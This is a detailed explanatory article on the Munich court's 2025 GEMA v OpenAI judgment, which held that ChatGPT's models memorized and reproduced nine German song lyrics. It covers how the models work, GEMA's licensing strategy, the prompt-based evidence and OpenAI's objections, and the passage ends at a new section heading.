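# GEMA v OpenAI: the Munich ruling on song lyrics memorized by ChatGPT

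## The case and the law behind it

In *GEMA v OpenAI*, a German copyright case, the Regional Court of Munich I (Landgericht München I) held on 11 November 2025 that OpenAI had infringed the copyright in nine German song lyrics in two ways. First, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, language models behind OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, had memorized the lyrics. A user could recover them from the trained models word for word or nearly so, and the court treated this memorization as an unlawful copy. Second, ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics in answer to simple questions, such as a request for the words of a named song. The court ordered OpenAI to stop, to disclose its use of the lyrics and to pay damages. This first-instance ruling is not final, and OpenAI's appeal is pending at the Higher Regional Court of Munich (file number 6 U 3662/25 e).

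The claimant, GEMA, is a collecting society, which licenses and enforces rights on behalf of many composers, lyricists and music publishers. It sued two OpenAI companies. The American company ran ChatGPT in the European Economic Area from its launch on 30 November 2022 until 14 December 2023, when the Irish company took over. The American company also offers the mobile app that people in Germany can download. These details come from the judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), whose title means roughly "unlawful reproduction through memorization of works in and by an AI language model". The published version replaces brand names with "the defendants", "the chatbot" and "models 4 and 4o".

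Three judges of the court's 42nd Civil Chamber decided the case, with Elke Schwager presiding. According to the legal news service JUVE Patent (Klos, 2025), the chamber dates from 2020 and regularly hears licence claims against large internet companies. In 2024 it ruled that TikTok could not use copyrighted film sequences without payment.

The nine lyrics are the work of nine writers. Rolf Zuckowski wrote three: "Es schneit" (It's snowing), "In der Weihnachtsbäckerei" (In the Christmas bakery) and "Wie schön, dass du geboren bist" (How lovely that you were born). Herbert Grönemeyer wrote "Bochum" and "Männer" (Men). Kristina Bach wrote "Atemlos" (Breathless), Reinhard Mey wrote "Über den Wolken" (Above the clouds), and Jan Vetter wrote "Junge" (Boy), which the band Die Ärzte performs. Thomas Eckart, Inga Humpe, Peter Plate and Ulf Leo Sommer co-wrote "36 Grad" (36 degrees), a song by the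 band 2raumwohnung.

### Chronology

- **19 December 2023.** GEMA wrote to the parent company of the OpenAI group and pointed to the opt-out on GEMA's website, a declaration forbidding the copying of its works for text and data mining.
- **6 November 2024.** GEMA's lawyers sent the OpenAI companies a formal warning letter (*Abmahnung*), the usual step before a German copyright suit.
- **13 November 2024.** GEMA brought its claim; the exact day comes from a case summary by the law firm CMS, CMS's *GEMA v OpenAI*.
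- **30 April 2025.** OpenAI withdrew GPT-4 from ChatGPT in Germany. It presented GPT-5 on 7 August.
- **29 September 2025.** The chamber heard the case. Schwager introduced it for more than an hour, and Klos reports that a result in GEMA's favor was already becoming apparent.
- **11 November 2025.** The chamber gave judgment, largely for GEMA.

The ruling dates from November 2025, although some reports and debate in early 2026 gave the impression that it was new. The judgment carries that date, and *Media review GEMA vs OpenAI*, compiled by the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition in Munich, lists press coverage from 11 November 2025. The confusion has two likely causes. Several German law journals printed the judgment in their 2026 volumes, so lawyers often cite it with a 2026 reference. Also, on 9 March 2026, the same presiding judge heard GEMA's separate suit against the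 music generator Suno. *GEMA VS. THE AI TITANS (SUNO.AI & OPENAI)* (Henneberg, 2026) describes that hearing from the courtroom. When the court ruled against Suno that July, the music site laut.de noted in *KI-Urteil* (2026) that the OpenAI judgment was still under appeal.

### How a language model produces text

The judges first described how the models work and included that description among the undisputed facts. Neither side disputed that the nine lyrics were in OpenAI's training data, which claimants in such cases often struggle to prove.

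GPT stands for "generative pretrained transformer", a type of neural network made up of layers of artificial neurons. Each neuron takes in numbers from other neurons, performs a calculation and passes on the result. Each connection has a weight that determines how strongly one neuron's output affects the next. Training adjusts these weights, which are also called parameters.

Training starts by cutting text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each distinct token receives a whole number as its index. The model then represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers that expresses its meaning and its closeness to other tokens. The judgment does not explain how training sets these numbers. The computer predicts the next token in a training text, compares the prediction with the actual next token, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual token more likely. It repeats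 this across an enormous quantity of text. In a later phase, developers train the model on selected prompts with ideal answers, and human reviewers compare alternative answers for qualities such as clarity, relevance and politeness.

The software splits a user's prompt into tokens too, and adds a second vector to each token's vector to represent its position in the sequence. A mechanism called attention then calculates how much each part of the input bears on the others. This calculation passes through many layers, and the judges noted that researchers do not yet fully understand what each layer does.

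At the end every candidate for the next token has a raw score, the logit. (The judgment uses "logit" for the candidate itself; in computer science the word means the score.) A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. The judgment gives no formula, but the standard one, for a candidate $i$ with score $z_i$, is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice. Suppose three candidates have scores of 4, 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1 their probabilities are about 84%, 11% and 4%. Raising the temperature to 2 flattens them to 63%, 23% and 14%, so the less likely tokens turn up more often and the output varies more. Lowering it to 0.5 gives the favorite 98%. At 0, where the formula no longer works, the software by convention always takes the most probable token. Advanced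 users can set the temperature themselves through OpenAI's programming interface.

Other settings narrow the choice further, such as "top-k" sampling, which keeps only the *k* most probable tokens. The software then draws a token using a random-number generator, which always produces the same sequence of numbers from the same starting value, or seed. It appends the token to the text and runs the whole text through the model again to get the next one, repeating this until the answer is complete.

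The software never opens a file of song texts during this loop, but it can still output a lyric. If training has pushed the probability of each successive word close to 100%, the random draw is unlikely to change the result. The judges noted that, at least in individual cases, models produce output partly identical to their training data, for instance because a passage appeared on many websites and so entered the training data more than once. Researchers have found no way to prevent this completely. The central dispute in the case was whether parameters with this property contain a copy of the lyric in the legal sense.

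### The rights in a song lyric

Copyright protects a lyric if it is the author's own intellectual creation. Single words are not protected, and the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose interpretation of EU law is final, holds that the creation lies in how the author chooses, arranges and combines them. The Munich judges had no doubt that all nine lyrics qualify. Copyright gives its holder several exclusive rights, and the case mainly concerned two of them.

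The reproduction right is the exclusive right to make copies. It is set out in section 16 of the German Copyright Act (*Urheberrechtsgesetz*, UrhG) and in Article 2 of the EU's InfoSoc Directive of 2001, which covers direct and indirect, temporary and permanent copies, whole or partial, in any form. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, treats any physical fixation of a work as a copy if it can make the work perceptible to the human senses, directly or indirectly. *GEMA vs. OpenAI*, the longer commentary by the law firm CMS, explains that indirect perception means some intermediate step is necessary. A printed song sheet can be perceived directly, while an MP3 file needs a player to make the song audible, but both are copies. Under section 23 UrhG, protection also extends, up to a limit, to altered versions, so small changes to the text do not remove it from the author's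 control.

Making available to the public, under section 19a UrhG, is the exclusive right to offer a work so that people can access it when and where they choose, for example by posting a lyric on a website. Offering access is enough, even if there is no physical copy and nobody ever reads the page. EU law treats this right as one form of a broader right, communication to the public, and some English accounts of the ruling, including CMS's, use the broader name for the same finding.

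A use that falls under either right is lawful only if the rightsholder has consented or a statute permits it without consent. Such a statutory permission is called an exception (in German, a *Schranke*, often translated as "limitation"). Each exception, such as those for quotation and private copying, has its own purpose and conditions. Unlike the American defense of fair use, German law does not let a court excuse a use merely because it seems fair or valuable on balance.

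The most important exception for AI training covers text and data mining, under section 44b UrhG and Article 4 of the EU's 2019 DSM Directive. It allows copying for automated analysis that extracts information such as patterns, trends and correlations, unless the rightsholder has opted out. Section 60d UrhG contains a separate exception for research organizations.

### EU law and the reach of a regional court's judgment

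Much of this German law carries out EU law. A directive sets a result that every member state's law must achieve, and each national parliament writes its own provisions to do so. German judges apply the German provision, but they have to read it in line with the directive. The term "reproduction" has to mean the same in every member state, so German judges cannot give it their own definition. If its meaning is doubtful, a national court can refer a question to the Court of Justice. Referral is optional for a court of first instance but generally mandatory for a court whose decision cannot be appealed.

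GEMA formally applied for a referral to the Court of Justice on 12 June 2025, and Klos reports that OpenAI wanted one as well. The Munich chamber declined. It saw no doubt about the meaning of the two rights, and it considered the text and data mining exception so clearly inapplicable that no question needed referring. It also pointed to a Hungarian court's referral on AI training, case C-250/25, which had reached the Court of Justice in April 2025. The refusal was confident, given that both sides wanted European guidance and the chamber conceded elsewhere in the judgment that the highest courts had not yet settled the reach of the reproduction right or of the exception, and that no clearly dominant opinion had formed.

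Although the defendants are based in Dublin and the United States, the chamber found that it had jurisdiction under the rules for wrongs that take effect in Germany. It applied German law because copyright works country by country, and GEMA was seeking protection in Germany.

A regional court is the court of first instance for a claim of this size. Its judgments can be appealed to the Higher Regional Court and then, on points of law, to the Federal Court of Justice. German law has no general rule of binding precedent, so the judgment binds only GEMA and the two OpenAI companies in this dispute. Other courts are free to follow it, just as the Munich judges chose to use an analysis of the stages of AI training from a 2024 judgment of the Regional Court of Hamburg.

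The dispute also covered only nine lyrics and two models, both of them older versions by the time of judgment. Klos reports that the parties disagreed at the hearing about whether newer versions infringe too. OpenAI later stressed that the decision was "for a limited set of lyrics". That is accurate about what the ruling orders and whom it binds, but the reasoning is relevant beyond this case because it rests on EU concepts and on properties that other language models share. The judges wrote that the question concerns all authors whose works have served to train models. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, likewise calls the ruling a strong signal despite its limits. SUISA, the collecting society in Switzerland, which is outside the EU, considers it a good indication of how European courts might decide (*Munich AI ruling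 in summary*, 2025).

### The questions and the court's answers

- Could GEMA sue over these lyrics? Yes.
- Were the lyrics in GPT-4 and GPT-4o? Yes, the models had memorized them.
- Is that memorization a reproduction under copyright law? Yes.
- Does the text and data mining exception, or any other, permit it? No.
- Had the rightsholders consented? No.
- Did ChatGPT's answers infringe copyright as well? Yes, both the reproduction right and the right of making available to the public.
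- Does an exception such as quotation, pastiche or private copying cover those answers? No.
- Who is responsible for answers to simple prompts, OpenAI or the user? OpenAI.
- Did ChatGPT violate the writers' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them? No. GEMA lost on this point.
- Is GEMA entitled to an injunction, to information and to damages? Yes, with the amount of damages still open.

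## How GEMA assembled its rights and its licensing demands

GEMA could sue over the nine lyrics only with rights that the writers and their publishers had given it. German law does not let authors transfer copyright itself, but they can grant someone else a right to use the work, and the holder of an exclusive right can sue infringers in its own name. A claimant therefore has to show the court an unbroken chain of contracts from the author to itself. If a contract is missing, the right may belong to somebody else, who could bring the same claim again.

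A composer or lyricist who joins GEMA signs a standard contract, the *Berechtigungsvertrag*, which transfers a list of rights to GEMA as trustee. The contract covers all the member's existing works and any they create while it runs. GEMA then licenses radio stations, concert promoters and streaming services, collects their fees and distributes the money. In 2021 it took in about €1.04 billion, spent 14.7% of that on its own costs and had €886 million to distribute. These figures come from GEMA's *Tagesordnung für die Versammlung der ordentlichen Mitglieder* (2022), the agenda of that year's members' meeting.

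GEMA holds only the rights on the list. The clause on recording and copying music excludes "graphic rights", meaning rights in the printed notes and words, unless another clause provides otherwise. In 2020 the members approved a clause that let them also give GEMA the graphic rights in lyrics for interactive online uses. It was at least open to argument whether that clause covered a chatbot that displays a lyric as text, or the training behind it.

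### The opt-out, 2022 to 2024

In May 2022 GEMA's members gave it the power to opt out of text and data mining under section 44b UrhG on their behalf. A new sentence in the standard contract made this power part of the reproduction right that members hand over. (LG München I dates the meeting to 15–17 May; GEMA (2022), in its press release, to 17–19 May.)

GEMA argued in the motion that text and data mining was an important technical basis for making music with AI, that the exception brought authors no payment, and that an opt-out could become the basis for paid licences. Such licences would require someone to bundle large repertoires, as collecting societies do. GEMA called the change an attempt to open up new licensing and promised to watch how it worked in practice. It was therefore planning to charge for this kind of use half a year before OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

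GEMA also published an opt-out on its website. According to GEMA's *Text and data mining*, it did so as soon as section 44b took effect in June 2021. If so, the first declaration came almost a year before the members expressly gave GEMA the power to make it. OpenAI argued that GEMA had no authority to opt out, that the notice had appeared on the site's legal information page (*Impressum*) only in 2024, and that it was not machine-readable. The judges did not need to settle these points, because they held that the exception did not cover memorization.

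A notice on GEMA's own website also has a practical weakness, because crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for training, find lyrics on other people's sites. The operators of those sites control robots.txt, the file that marks which pages crawlers should leave alone. As GEMA pointed out in court, robots.txt can only exclude directories and addresses, so nobody can use it to reserve the rights in one song wherever it appears.

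GEMA therefore required its licensees to declare an opt-out, under its 2023 terms for music on the internet. In its own declaration, GEMA (2023) specifies that they must do this in machine-readable form, and that anyone who wants to mine the repertoire must contact GEMA. But the terms bind only licensees. GEMA told the court that it had granted no licences for online use of the nine lyrics, so the terms could not have protected them on the lyrics sites that a crawler was likely to visit.

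### The special agreements of late 2024

Around the time it sued, GEMA signed special agreements for the nine lyrics with the music publishers and with every writer personally. The agreements refer back to the standard contracts, and their stated purpose is to avoid any legal uncertainty. The exclusion of graphic rights is a plausible source of that uncertainty, although the judges did not identify a source.

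The first clause gives GEMA the exclusive right to use the lyrics, with or without sound, in AI models and systems and in applications built on them. It expressly covers training, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), the processing of context information, and output, as well as chatbots and AI search engines.

ChatGPT had been running since November 2022, but a right granted in late 2024 does not by itself give GEMA the claims for earlier infringements. The writers therefore also assigned GEMA their claims to information, damages and the return of unjust enrichment. Some rights are too personal to transfer, so in two further clauses the writers authorized GEMA to sue in its own name if AI systems distorted their lyrics or violated their personality rights by publishing altered versions.

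### OpenAI's objections to the chain of rights

OpenAI disputed almost every part of GEMA's claim to the rights. It argued that GEMA had not produced a complete chain of contracts or checked that it held the exclusive rights. It called the standard contracts void because they lacked the transparency German law requires of standard terms. It said the clauses on distortion and personality rights were a blank authorization whose extent the writers could not have recognized, and that such rights were too personal for anyone else to enforce. It also pointed out that the writers had assigned only existing claims, while GEMA also wanted compensation for future damage.

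On the copyright claims, which made up most of the case, the judges first found that GEMA was enforcing its own right. It held the exclusive right to use the lyrics in AI systems, so it could sue without further authorization.

The 2024 agreements say that the writers "transfer" rights, although the correct legal term is "grant". OpenAI concluded from this that the agreements were about passing on rights the writers had already granted to third parties. The judges found the wording imprecise but harmless, since any informed reader could see that the writers meant to grant GEMA a right of use. They attributed the word to the age of GEMA's contracts, which date back to before the present Copyright Act, when authors could still transfer copyright outright. They also noted that neither side claimed the publishers had received exclusive AI rights earlier.

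GEMA brought the personality claims in its own name to enforce other people's rights. German procedure permits this if the holder has authorized it and the claimant has a legitimate interest of its own. The judges found that GEMA had an economic interest because it licenses the lyrics. They also rejected the argument that the authorization was a blank one, because the parties had written the clauses for these particular infringements and the lyricists knew which distortions were meant. Some rights are so personal that only the holder may sue over them, but the judges found that this did not prevent GEMA from suing over a chatbot's attribution of altered lyrics to a writer. The court therefore considered the claim, but rejected it.

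The judges answered the point about future damage only by saying that the writers had assigned the claims. GEMA probably also has its own claims for any later damage, because it has held the exclusive rights since late 2024.

GEMA's right to sue was therefore based on agreements written for nine songs. The judges did not say whether the standard contract alone would have been enough for a claim about lyrics in a language model. GEMA may need similar signed agreements before it can sue over other lyrics, and a publisher planning such a case would be wise to get them before sending a warning letter.

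### The licence model for generative AI

GEMA published its terms for generative AI in September 2024, two months before it sued OpenAI, and says it was the first collecting society in the world to do so. That month its representatives discussed AI and copyright at the Reeperbahn Festival in Hamburg. GEMA's report on the event, *AI and music*, describes generative AI in music as a market worth billions. The estimate comes from a study commissioned by GEMA and its French counterpart, SACEM, which both have an interest in the result.

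GEMA's *Two components* describes the two parts of its licence model. Under the first, the provider of a generative AI service pays 30% of all net income from the AI model or system, including subscription fees. If there is little or no income, the provider pays a minimum royalty that depends on the amount of output. The licence covers initial training and fine-tuning, regardless of the format in which the developer used the music.

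Every provider on the German market would have to pay, wherever the training took place. Otherwise a developer could avoid the fee by training abroad. GEMA justifies linking the fee to output by citing research suggesting that training data remains embedded in trained models. It soon made the same argument in court about the nine lyrics.

The second component applies to people who later use the output, for instance as background music or on a streaming platform. GEMA wants rightsholders to receive at least as much from this use as from purely human music. In its AI charter of November 2024, GEMA (2024) also asks for a share when developers train on synthetic data, because that data derives from human works.

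If the minimum works as a floor, as minimum royalties usually do, the provider's annual fee under the first component is

$$F = \max(0.30\,N,\; m\,Q)$$

where $N$ is net income, $Q$ is the number of tracks generated and $m$ is the minimum rate per track. Take an imaginary music generator with a net income of €10 million from German subscribers. It owes €3 million. Now suppose that the same service is free, earns €100,000 from advertising and generates 50 million tracks. Thirty percent of its income is only €30,000. GEMA's description gives no figure for $m$, but at an assumed tenth of a cent per track the minimum comes to €50,000, and the provider owes that instead. A café that plays the tracks would pay separately under the second component.

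GEMA's description also doesn't define "net income". An AI company that is allowed to deduct its computing costs could have very little net income to share. The rate is easier to defend for a music generator than for a product that also writes emails and computer code. If book authors, news publishers and picture agencies each demanded the same share of a general chatbot's net income as GEMA does, the four claims would total 120% of that income.

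GEMA told the court that the licensing model behind these figures covers songs as music and does not apply to the nine lyrics in the suit. The judges relied on that clarification when they considered OpenAI's claim that GEMA was abusing its rights.

### The accusation of abuse

OpenAI argued that GEMA was suing only to force through an impermissible licence model. It said GEMA had picked a small part of its repertoire and was using vague wording to obtain an injunction that reached far beyond the actual infringements. It also argued that a collecting society has no genuine interest in stopping anyone from using its works, because it must license them on reasonable terms.

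The judges agreed that the ban on abusing rights applies to copyright claims. German law derives this ban from the principle of good faith, and EU law also recognizes it. But the judges found no abuse by GEMA, because it was doing its statutory job of looking after its members' rights, which includes stopping unlicensed use as well as selling licences. GEMA had not offered OpenAI any particular licence model, and the one OpenAI criticized did not cover these lyrics.

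OpenAI was right that GEMA wants licences. GEMA had said so in the 2022 motion, and it describes lawsuits on its AI information page as test cases that it brings when it cannot reach an amicable solution. Seeking licences does not make the suit abusive, because an exclusive right has a price only if its owner can forbid the use. A society that could never obtain an injunction would have to accept whatever a developer chose to pay.

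When the judges considered whether the injunction was proportionate, they noted that OpenAI could avoid it by taking a licence. They did not say what a licence should cost, and since there is no published rate for lyrics, the two sides would have to negotiate a price.

### Why GEMA brought two cases

GEMA also largely won its separate suit against Suno, though that judgment is not final either. GEMA most likely brought two cases because ChatGPT returns text and Suno produces audio, so the natural claim against OpenAI concerns lyrics and the one against Suno concerns songs. Kristina Bach's "Atemlos" is in both cases, and *KI-Urteil* lists it among the six songs in the Suno case.

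The evidence also differs between lyrics and music. In ZEVEDI's *Generative KI und die Musikbranche*, an interview by a German research center for responsible digitalization, GEMA's chief counsel Kai Welp said that GEMA does not know whose works are in the training data. He added that the AI services had publicly said they took everything they could find on the internet. A claimant without this knowledge has to start from the output. That is fairly simple for lyrics, because anyone can compare the chatbot's answer with the original word by word, but for music a court has to decide whether melody, harmony and rhythm are similar enough.

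GEMA's standard contract centers on music, but it had arranged special agreements for the lyrics. Because the cases were separate, a defect in those agreements could not endanger the claim over music.

### Individual deals and collective licences

By December 2026, the major record labels and the next largest companies had negotiated their own licence deals with some of the AI music services, according to *Der KI-Round-up* (Schwarzkopp, 2026) in the German trade magazine MusikWoche. Through such deals, Warner Music settled its dispute with Suno and Universal Music settled with Udio, both of which are music generators.

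GEMA still offers its two-component model to generative services. For other AI companies, it has created PLAI by GEMA, a training dataset that combines sound files, descriptive data and all the necessary rights. GEMA developed the dataset with several music industry partners for tools that help musicians with tasks such as analysis and transcription. GEMA says it treats these tools differently because they do not generate music that competes with the works used to train them.

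Other kinds of authors face the same choice between individual and collective licences. VG Bild-Kunst, the German collecting society for visual artists, photographers and filmmakers, put the choice to its members in July 2024. *Antrag 11* (2024), a motion on film authors, proposed that the society take over both the opt-out and the right to license, arguing that only a collective licence makes sense for AI training. *Antrag 13 Rechteeinräumung zum Training großer Sprachmodelle (KI)* (2024), which dealt with language models, acknowledged that publishers, agencies and producers want to keep control of their own portfolios.

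The case for collective licensing is strongest for general chatbots. A developer that trains on a large part of the web uses works by millions of people and cannot negotiate with each of them. A single lyricist also has little bargaining power against a company the size of OpenAI. A collecting society can license a whole repertoire in one contract and distribute the money.

But a collective licence puts famous and obscure catalogues under the same terms, and an author who objects to AI training on principle may not want a society to sell permission for it. Owners of valuable catalogues can often get more by negotiating alone, as Warner and Universal evidently expected to. If they stay out, the society has less repertoire to offer, and the developer still has to negotiate with them separately. The developer of a music generator would need more than a GEMA licence in any case, because record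 companies usually own the rights in sound recordings.

Both kinds of licence also require the two sides to agree on a price. *Wege zur KI-Grundvergütung* ("Paths to a basic AI remuneration"), an academic article, observes that even a strict duty to obtain consent before training relies mainly on licences and the free market. A statute could fix the payment instead. The Munich judges mentioned that lawyers were discussing a new exception for AI training that would include payment to authors, but added that this was not existing law.

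In November 2026 the German government proposed its own statutory payment in response to an EU consultation on copyright. Schwarzkopp (2026), in *Bundesregierung will Suno & Co für generierte Musik zur Kasse bitten*, summarizes the plan based on a report by the news agency dpa. AI providers would pay when their systems generate content that competes with human works, and collecting societies would distribute the money. The government also wants providers on the EU market to prove that they comply with EU copyright law, wherever they trained their models, but it warned that new rules could make AI models more expensive or less widely available.

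Like GEMA, the government would charge for what a system generates. But only rightsholders who leave their works free for AI training would receive the payment, while those who opt out would have to negotiate their own licences. GEMA has opted out for its entire repertoire. If the EU adopted the plan in this form, GEMA and its members would have to either withdraw that opt-out to claim the statutory payment or keep it and continue asking for 30%.

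## How GEMA tested ChatGPT and what persuaded the court

GEMA could not look inside GPT-4 or GPT-4o, so its lawyers asked ChatGPT for the nine lyrics and compared the answers with the originals. That comparison became the central evidence of memorization. LG München I reports no measurements of the models' parameters and mentions no court-appointed expert.

### The questions and the set-up

For each song, the lawyers submitted a screenshot of one conversation in German. They asked ChatGPT for the song's lyrics, its writer or its chorus, and then for the first and second verses. Apart from the title, their requests contained none of the song's words.

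GEMA's lawyers used several accounts to test the ordinary ChatGPT, which ran GPT-4, and custom assistants, which ran GPT-4o. Paying customers can set up these assistants for their own purposes. The lawyers told the assistants to act as experts in song lyrics, and added a note that the chatbot knew every lyric and could give it correctly and completely. They also switched off the assistants' web search, and the judges recorded that ChatGPT had not searched online for any of the answers. With search on, it could have copied the lyrics from a web page, and the answers would not have been evidence of what the model's parameters contained.

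The published judgment does not break down the answers by model or assistant. However, *Copyright in Formaldehyde*, a Wolters Kluwer blog post critical of the ruling, attributes the most problematic answers from GPT-4o to the "expert" assistants and describes separate results for GPT-4.

One exhibit contained the original lyrics, a second contained the screenshots, and a third showed the two side by side. The lawyers asked ChatGPT for the lyrics again, and also for the chorus and verses and for the guitar chords. If it returned only chords, they asked for the words. These queries produced more answers for all nine songs. The judges did not report how often the lawyers asked each question or how many attempts failed.

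### What came back

Each of the nine answers differed from the original lyrics in at least one place. The judges found that the answers contained such large parts of five lyrics that they didn't need a passage-by-passage analysis. For the other four, the judges identified the matching passages.

| Song | Matching text | Words in the matching passage | Of these, words from the title |
|---|---|---|---|
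| "Atemlos", "Bochum", "Junge", "In der Weihnachtsbäckerei", "Wie schön, dass du geboren bist" | Large parts of the lyric | No count given | No count given |
| "Über den Wolken" | First verse and chorus | About 75 | 3 |
| "Es schneit" | Chorus, with different punctuation | 34 | 8 |
| "36 Grad" | Chorus | 25 | 4 |
| "Männer" | First four lines of the first verse | 15 | 4 |

The judges counted the words for "36 Grad" and "Männer"; the other figures come from counting the passages they printed. In all four of these answers, ChatGPT mixed genuine lines with invented ones. For "36 Grad", it gave the chorus word for word but made up a first verse when the lawyers then asked for it. It also credited "36 Grad" and "Junge" to the bands that perform them instead of the writers.

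Some accounts overstate these results. SUISA, for example, cites "Männer" as a lyric ChatGPT could output in full, but the judges found only those four lines.

### The judges' inference

Under section 286 of the German Code of Civil Procedure, judges weigh all the evidence and decide according to their own conviction whether a disputed fact is true. They must be sure enough that no serious practical doubt remains, but they do not need scientific certainty. The Munich judges reached that conviction by ruling out other explanations.

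1. The nine lyrics were in the training data, which OpenAI did not dispute.
2. ChatGPT returned clearly recognizable parts of them.
3. The requests were very simple and supplied no content, so the words had not come from the user.
4. The lyrics were too long and complex for chance to explain the match.
5. The lyrics were therefore in the models.

The judges took the method from computer science papers that GEMA had submitted. They wrote that if the training data is known, comparing it with the output can establish memorization, as long as the prompts are simple and the text is long enough. They set no minimum length. The fourth step is also less precise than it should be, because it refers to the length of the lyrics. The chance of a coincidence depends on the length of the passage ChatGPT returned, which was 15 words for "Männer".

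GEMA had also proposed an easier form of proof, prima facie evidence (*Anscheinsbeweis*), which lets a German court infer a fact from how things typically happen unless the opponent shows a serious possibility that this case was different. GEMA argued that a system that returns a text it was fed has typically stored it. OpenAI replied that no such rule of experience exists. The judges did not need prima facie evidence because they were fully convinced without it. The Swiss data law site datenrecht.ch presents it as part of the court's reasoning, but in the judgment it appears only as GEMA's argument.

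A German appeal court normally adopts the first court's findings of fact unless there are specific reasons to doubt them, so on appeal OpenAI has to show a flaw in the test or in the conclusion the judges drew from it.

### OpenAI's objections

OpenAI argued that GEMA had provoked the answers by trying the prompts several times. The judges found this implausible because the prompts were so simple, but that does not fully answer the objection. If a tester makes many attempts and submits only the best, a coincidence becomes more likely. Suppose a model that has not memorized a passage guesses each of its words correctly with probability $q$. For a passage of $n$ words, the probability of at least one perfect match in $N$ attempts is

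$$P = 1 - (1 - q^n)^N$$

A model that guesses one word in five correctly has about a 1 in 49,000 chance of producing, at least once in a thousand attempts, all 11 words of "Männer" that the title does not supply. At one word in two, a very generous rate for a lyric, the chance rises to 39%. Even at that rate, it is about 1 in 2,100 for the 21 words of "36 Grad" that the title does not supply, and practically zero for "Über den Wolken". These figures are only an illustration, because real models do not guess each word independently. They suggest that repeated attempts cannot explain the longer matches, but for "Männer" it would have been useful to know the number of attempts.

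OpenAI's second complaint was that the "expert" label had steered the model away from its neutral behavior. *Copyright in Formaldehyde* makes a similar point and calls the GPT-4o results targeted regurgitation under engineered conditions. The label probably did make the assistants more willing to recite, but it contained no lyrics, so the words did not come from it. It may even have hurt GEMA's results, since an assistant told that it knows every lyric is more likely to invent a verse than to admit that it doesn't know one. The objection is stronger on the question of how often an ordinary user would receive these lyrics.

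OpenAI also said that GEMA's exhibits showed inconsistent answers. This is compatible with memorization, because ChatGPT chooses its words partly at random. Lemley and Cooper (2026) note in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* that for many works, a model may produce hundreds of answers that do not match along with a single verbatim passage. (Lemley, a law professor, has represented AI developers in copyright cases; Cooper, a computer scientist, co-wrote one of the papers the Munich judges cited.) The judges did not require identical answers. They said that even if the law required the lyrics to be repeatedly retrievable, the further queries proved that they were.

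Finally, OpenAI described nearly all the answers as hallucinations, meaning invented or false output, rather than regurgitation. This was partly right for the answers as a whole, since four of them contained a good deal of invented text. But an invented verse doesn't show that the genuine chorus before it appeared by coincidence. The judges considered separately, when they dealt with the output, whether copyright protects such short passages.

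These objections reflected a disagreement about what a successful test proves. OpenAI said that researchers use "memorization" only for a model's ability to generate text identical to its training data, and that the output therefore could not prove that anything was fixed in the model. Lemley and Cooper instead treat memorization as a property of the trained model and extraction as a way to observe it. On their account, whether a text is encoded in the parameters does not depend on whether anyone manages to extract it. This supports the judges' factual finding but does not settle whether the encoding is legally a copy.

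### The 13-part riddle

To show that a user can provoke almost any output, OpenAI submitted a riddle it had given to the chatbot. The riddle had 13 tasks, each with a one-word answer. For example, the chatbot had to multiply six by six, give the usual abbreviation of the Bank for International Settlements, and name the goalkeeper of Germany's 2014 World Cup team. It then had to join the answers into one sentence, all in lower case and without comment.

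The tasks relied on double meanings. The bank's abbreviation, BIS, is also the German word for "until", and the goalkeeper's surname, Neuer, also means "new". The resulting 13 words combined the first two lines of the chorus of "Atemlos" with fragments of the chorus of "36 Grad". (The judges attributed the fragments to the third and fourth lines of that chorus, but in the text they printed both are in the third.)

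The judges accepted that users can provoke outputs, but thought this example supported GEMA. OpenAI had needed a long series of steering instructions that led away from the meaning of the lyrics, while GEMA had asked only a few plain questions.

OpenAI's author had chosen all 13 words and hidden each one in a task. A model that had never seen either song could have solved the riddle with general knowledge, so the output is not evidence of memorization. GEMA's lawyers supplied a three-word title and received about 75 words of "Über den Wolken". Since they had not supplied the rest and web search was off, it must have come from the model. The riddle does show that matching output alone does not prove memorization and that a court must also read the prompt, a check that GEMA's prompts passed.

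### Whether a chorus proves the whole lyric

GEMA claimed that the models contained all nine lyrics, complete and unchanged. The judges took a similar view. They defined memorization as training data being fully incorporated into the model's parameters, and later wrote that training had fully incorporated the lyrics.

The evidence does not go that far for four of the songs. Lemley and Cooper, citing Cooper's earlier work, draw the more careful conclusion that a model that can generate long verbatim passages of a book has at least those passages encoded in it. ChatGPT's reproduction of the chorus of "36 Grad" therefore shows that the chorus was in the model. The verse may have been there too, because failing to extract a text does not prove that it is absent. But it may not have been, since people quote a famous chorus far more often than a verse, and repetition in the training data makes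 memorization more likely.

GEMA blamed the errors on randomness in how words are chosen, a step it said came after the model itself. OpenAI denied that its technology had such a separate step. GEMA's explanation also fits poorly with another of its arguments, that the probabilities of memorized words are often so close to 100% that ChatGPT returns them almost inevitably. If each word of a 25-word verse had a probability of 99%, ChatGPT would return the whole verse intact about 78% of the time, so a completely invented verse would be surprising.

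The two arguments may be compatible. A request for "the first verse" leaves many plausible opening words, and one wrong word at the start can make the rest of the answer wrong. GEMA could have tested this by supplying the first line of the verse and checking whether the model continued correctly. The prompt would then have contained some of the lyrics, but only the words after the supplied line would have counted as evidence.

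The gap made little difference to the outcome, because the court's order covers the lyrics "in whole or in part". It would matter more if a claimant had to prove how much of a work a model contains.

### The missing controls

The most useful control would have been for the lawyers to ask the same questions, with the same settings, about songs that could not have been in the training data, such as unpublished lyrics by the same writers. If ChatGPT had invented all of those lyrics, the matches for the nine songs in the case would have been even more convincing. The lawyers could also have run every question with and without the "expert" label to measure its effect.

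OpenAI's programming interface offered another check, since it can return the probability of each token before temperature and sampling affect the choice. Very high probabilities throughout a chorus, followed by a sharp drop in the verse, would have suggested that the model had memorized only the chorus. The judgment contains no such figures for the nine lyrics.

The finding for the longer passages holds despite these omissions. It is hard to think of another source for a 75-word verse and chorus when the prompt contains only the title and search is off. The controls would have been most useful for "Männer" and for testing the claim that the models contained every lyric in full.

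### If OpenAI had denied training on the lyrics

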